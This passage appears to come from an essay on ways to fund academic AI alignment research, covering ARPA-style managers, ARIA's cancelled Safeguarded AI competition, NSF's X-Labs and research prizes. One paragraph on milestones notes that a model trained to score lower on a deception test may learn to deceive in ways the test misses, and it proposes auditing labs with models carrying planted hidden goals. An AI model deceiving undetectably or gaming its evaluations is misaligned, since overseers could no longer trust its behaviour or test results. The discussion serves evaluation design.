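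In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024), Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's internal records to compare the projects its managers chose with those that would have been chosen on reviewers' scores alone. The managers preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A manager would therefore be more likely to choose the more divisive of two proposals with the same average score.

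The biomedical researchers in Carson and colleagues' experiment also preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about, but their choices were hypothetical, while ARPA-E's managers were spending real money. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the managers' preference leads the agency to fund more uncertain and creative ideas. This suggests that an unusual alignment proposal would have a better chance with a knowledgeable manager than with a panel that averages its scores, though it doesn't establish that disputed projects turn out better.

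The model doesn't suit every subject. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that it depends on flexible administration and on managers with real authority to design programmes and to choose and manage projects. They think it fits research that meets three conditions:

- The research serves a mission.
- The technology is at the start of its "S-curve", the period of slow progress before rapid improvement and an eventual levelling-off.
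- The innovation system around it is inefficient, so that promising ideas don't reach the people who could pay for them or use them.

Alignment fits the ARPA model fairly well. It has a mission, many of its methods are immature, and companies underinvest in its general theory for the reasons Arrow gave. The harder problem is finding managers who can tell after 18 months whether a project has failed or has only produced a discouraging early result. If Manso's model is right, a manager who judges projects badly and has the power to stop them would push researchers back towards familiar methods.

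A professor would also be taking a risk on behalf of her students, because a programme manager's three-year term is shorter than an American doctorate and the next manager may want to fund something else.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried the ARPA approach on AI safety. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with £59 million, more than twice the budget of the Alignment Project, and one director, David Dalrymple. He wanted AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees, such as a proof that an AI controlling a power grid will keep it within its operators' limits.

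The programme had three parts. Technical Area 1 covered the mathematics and software for describing a system and its limits, Technical Area 2 covered the machine learning, and Technical Area 3 covered applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that £18 million, about 30% of the budget, was for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* let applicants propose their own technical milestones and kept reporting light, with a short update each quarter.

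ARIA called off the competition in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple says that the last four or five frontier models had improved so steadily that he expected many of the capabilities he wanted would arrive without ARIA's help. He had come to think that the agency would probably choose nobody. He hadn't realised he could stop so late in the process until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested doing it immediately.

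This is what supporters of the ARPA-style model hope for. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that an ARIA programme should seek something unlikely to happen without the agency, and that this work no longer met that standard. A conventional funder would probably have completed the competition and spent the £18 million anyway. That sum would also have covered the Alignment Project's 41 unsuccessful finalists.

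The decision also had drawbacks. It rested largely on one person's forecast of AI progress, and the applicants lost the chance to carry out plans they had spent months preparing. ARIA had at least paid for the planning, which most unsuccessful NSF applicants do unfunded, but this would be only a modest help to a professor who had started recruiting for a two-year project.

ARIA put more effort into the programme's Technical Area 1, and Nora Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist, succeeded Dalrymple as director. ARIA says it will now turn the tools into open software that others can use, and will move towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

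These changes affect how much of the money universities can get. Academic groups, such as Sam Staton's at Oxford, won many of the early grants for mathematical theory, so expanding that area should help universities. The move towards applications could favour companies. Counting the university projects on ARIA's published list wouldn't show universities' share of the funding, because the amounts vary so much. The cancelled award, for example, would have been worth more than many theory grants combined.

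### Laboratories that the NSF pays by milestone

An independent research organisation is a full-time research team that works outside universities and companies and whose funder supports the team as a whole. NSF announced in May 2026 that it would spend $1.5 billion over ten years on such teams, which it calls X-Labs.

Selection involves a written proposal of at most eight pages, then an oral presentation. The winners get up to $1.5 million for a preparatory phase of 9 to 12 months, about as much as the largest Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant paid over four years. The best move to Phase 1, which pays up to $50 million a year for two to three years, and can then apply for a further phase. Adam Russell, who runs the programme and previously worked at several ARPA-style agencies, told Ruiz (2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*) that the aim is to bet on teams instead of projects. He said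 the preparatory phase gives each team time to show that its idea is at least plausible.

*NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (Mervis, 2026) reports that perhaps six laboratories might receive as much as $300 million each over six years. Six at that maximum would cost $1.8 billion, more than the whole programme's budget, so some would have to get less.

The NSF will pay a laboratory only after the laboratory completes a milestone and the agency accepts the evidence. In Phase 1, "reporting milestones", such as quarterly reports, provide regular income. "Progress milestones" are worth substantially more in total, and each requires a measurable result that the NSF can verify.

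Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $20 million a year and expects to be paid $6 million for reports and $14 million for progress. If it earns half of the progress money, it receives $13 million and may have to lay people off. The NSF says it expects even good teams to miss some ambitious milestones, and it allows them to renegotiate. A team with salaries to pay still has a reason to set milestones it knows it can reach. It also needs money to cover its costs until each payment arrives, and a new non-profit may not have that money.

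R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported in July that NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing Phase 1 teams. The first proposals were due that month, so no team can have finished the preparatory phase yet.

### How independent an X-Lab has to be

A university can host a team during the preparatory phase. By Phase 1, NSF expects the team to pass an "autonomy factor test", which requires it to:

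- make research and partnership decisions in days, not weeks
- control its own spending, hiring, salaries and contracts
- change its technical approach without a parent institution's approval
- own the intellectual property it produces
- have a separate board, if it has one at all.

An ordinary university department would fail almost every part of this test. The NSF doesn't require a particular legal form, so a university could in principle set up a separate organisation that passes, but the university would then have little say over the research.

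The team's leaders must also work for it full-time from the start of Phase 1, unless the NSF makes an exception. *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) reports that, according to NSF staff, a team could reimburse a researcher's employer for her salary and benefits. A professor could therefore take several years' leave instead of resigning, if her university agreed.

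### Whether any topic covers alignment

NSF has announced five topics, and none is AI alignment. They are scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, quantum systems, AI for physical systems (which the agency now calls "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems"), designing proteins and genomes with predictable functions, and computers that use far less energy.

AI for physical systems comes closest to alignment research. The University of Colorado Boulder's guide for its researchers, *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, lists examples such as robot swarms, machines that adapt when they lose their connection, and training data that prepare robots for people's behaviour. A team could propose a safety system for robots, but that would resemble the control engineering that the NSF's earlier safety programme mostly funded. A group studying whether language models deceive their users would have no obvious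 place to apply.

In September the NSF asked the public to suggest further topics by 30 October, so it could still add alignment to the list. But each laboratory has to build a "platform technology", a tool that makes many other advances possible. Interpretability software might qualify, while a theory of how training shapes a model's goals probably wouldn't. The NSF also excludes technologies that already attract substantial investment from industry or venture capital, so an applicant would have to explain that companies spend heavily on AI but too little on the safety problem she wants to solve.

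Measurable milestones would be awkward too. If a laboratory is paid for halving the rate of deception on a test, it may succeed by producing a model that deceives in ways the test doesn't detect. It would be better to have outsiders train ten models and hide an unwanted goal in some of them, then pay the laboratory if it classifies at least eight of the ten correctly. The laboratory couldn't tailor its methods to the answers. But this works only for goals that someone knows how to plant, and the most worrying ones may arise unintentionally in training.

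Even if the NSF chose alignment, the money would take time to arrive. The agency allowed about four months for proposals after announcing the protein topic. If it did the same for an alignment topic announced in April 2027, then took three months to choose teams, the preparatory phase would end between August and November 2028. On the short timelines that Resolution's founders plan around, much of the useful period would be over before the laboratory received its main funding.

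### The case for independent laboratories

The best argument for X-Labs is that some research needs a large team to build one thing, and universities are badly set up for that. A doctoral student needs her own publications, so she has little reason to spend three years maintaining software for other people.

*How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, from the think tank IFP, argues that many projects using AI in science involve too much engineering, or too many disciplines, for an ordinary grant. IFP proposed 25 laboratories, each receiving $10–50 million a year for seven years. The total would be between $1.75 billion and $8.75 billion, so even the cheapest version is larger than the NSF's programme. The plan also included institutions for basic science, which would suit alignment theory better than the NSF's emphasis on technology does. IFP's co-founder Caleb Watney told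 Zhang that he would love to see more basic research funded this way. He also acknowledged that such large awards make it more important to pick the right team, and that it is difficult to oversee a team while leaving it alone.

Philanthropists have already tested a similar idea, the focused research organisation, a non-profit that works on one problem for a limited time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) says that the non-profit Convergent Research has launched ten of them in fields such as brain mapping, ocean carbon and software for mathematics. The paper credits such organisations with cutting one cost of studying proteins 27-fold and building the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets.

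These achievements are impressive but are weak evidence about the model as a whole. The essay's author, who helped to promote focused research organisations in 2020, picks out successes. Nobody has tested what similar teams would have done with the same money from ordinary grants. A measurement tool also has a fairly clear standard of success, which much of alignment lacks.

### The objections

Pierre Azoulay, who co-wrote the HHMI study, has argued in *Science* against using government money to expand independent laboratories. Pacheco-Torgal's blog post *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same essay. According to this summary, grants are wasteful and conservative, but institutes with their own budgets also develop bureaucracies and hierarchies. Grants let scientists move, offer them several sources of money, and support the graduate education that later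 research depends on.

Pacheco-Torgal adds that a researcher with a grant can leave a bad director and take the money with her. In an X-Lab, the money belongs to the laboratory. This matters in alignment, where a researcher may decide that her team's whole approach is mistaken. She could leave an X-Lab, but without funds, and there might not be another X-Lab to join.

The worry about entrenched institutions applies less to X-Labs than to permanent institutes, because the NSF can end its support after each phase. But short phases provide less of the security that made the HHMI appointments attractive, and Phase 1 lasts no longer than a typical project grant.

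Other critics think X-Labs are taking money from basic research. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called the programme a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*. In June the NSF cut the budget of one unit for mathematics and physical sciences by 30%, from about $260 million. Van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%* that unnamed sources told *Science* they suspected the agency was making room for X-Labs.

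The evidence for that suspicion is thin. The Federation of American Scientists says that X-Labs use the budget of the NSF's technology directorate, which Congress created for such experiments. By September, press reports mainly blamed the $1 billion set aside for the grand challenges programme instead, according to *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026). Wherever the money comes from, the X-Labs average of $150 million a year could instead support 1,500 project grants of the typical American size at any one time.

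X-Labs are also open to political interference, because officials decide whether a laboratory has met each milestone and whether it enters the next phase. However, the proposed government-wide rule on cancelling grants may not apply to them, because they use a special type of contract that is exempt from the NSF's usual grant rules.

### Effects on universities

An alignment X-Lab would probably produce more alignment research, but universities would not necessarily do more of it, and in the short term they might do less.

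If the laboratory hired ten professors who each supervise five doctoral students, fifty students would need new supervisors or would have to manage with one who worked full-time elsewhere. Few departments have a second alignment specialist who could take over. Some students could work in the laboratory, which can hire part-time staff and pay universities as subcontractors. But a laboratory under pressure to meet its milestones will often prefer an experienced engineer to a student who needs teaching.

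The effect on universities depends on where the laboratory recruits. An X-Lab sets its own salaries, so it could attract researchers from AI companies more easily than a project grant can. Universities would gain if those researchers published their work and later took academic posts. The laboratory could also maintain software and large models for any professor to use. The NSF requires every team to plan how to make its technology widely accessible, but it also expects teams to pursue commercial uses, so free access isn't certain.

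*NSF experiments with new kind of science funding* predicts that universities will have to adapt to mid-career academics who want to spend time at an X-Lab. A university that held a professor's post open for five years, and counted what she built at the laboratory towards promotion, would be more likely to get her back. Without such an arrangement, an assistant professor would be unwise to go, because tenure depends on papers, which most of the laboratory's milestones don't require.

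### Prizes

A prize costs much less than a laboratory and does not require researchers to move. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021), by Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi, compared topics whose researchers had won prizes with similar topics whose researchers had not. In the five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers. Growth was greater when the prize was for recent work, was specific to one discipline or came with money.

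Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, and matching on past growth can't fully correct for that. But a prize would be a cheap way to get even a small part of the effect. An annual award of $250,000 for recent academic alignment research would cost about as much as one research engineer. The judges would compare finished work, so nobody would have to define a solution in advance, as the Wolfskehl Prize required. The award wouldn't fund students or GPUs, so it could encourage only professors who already had some way to do the research.
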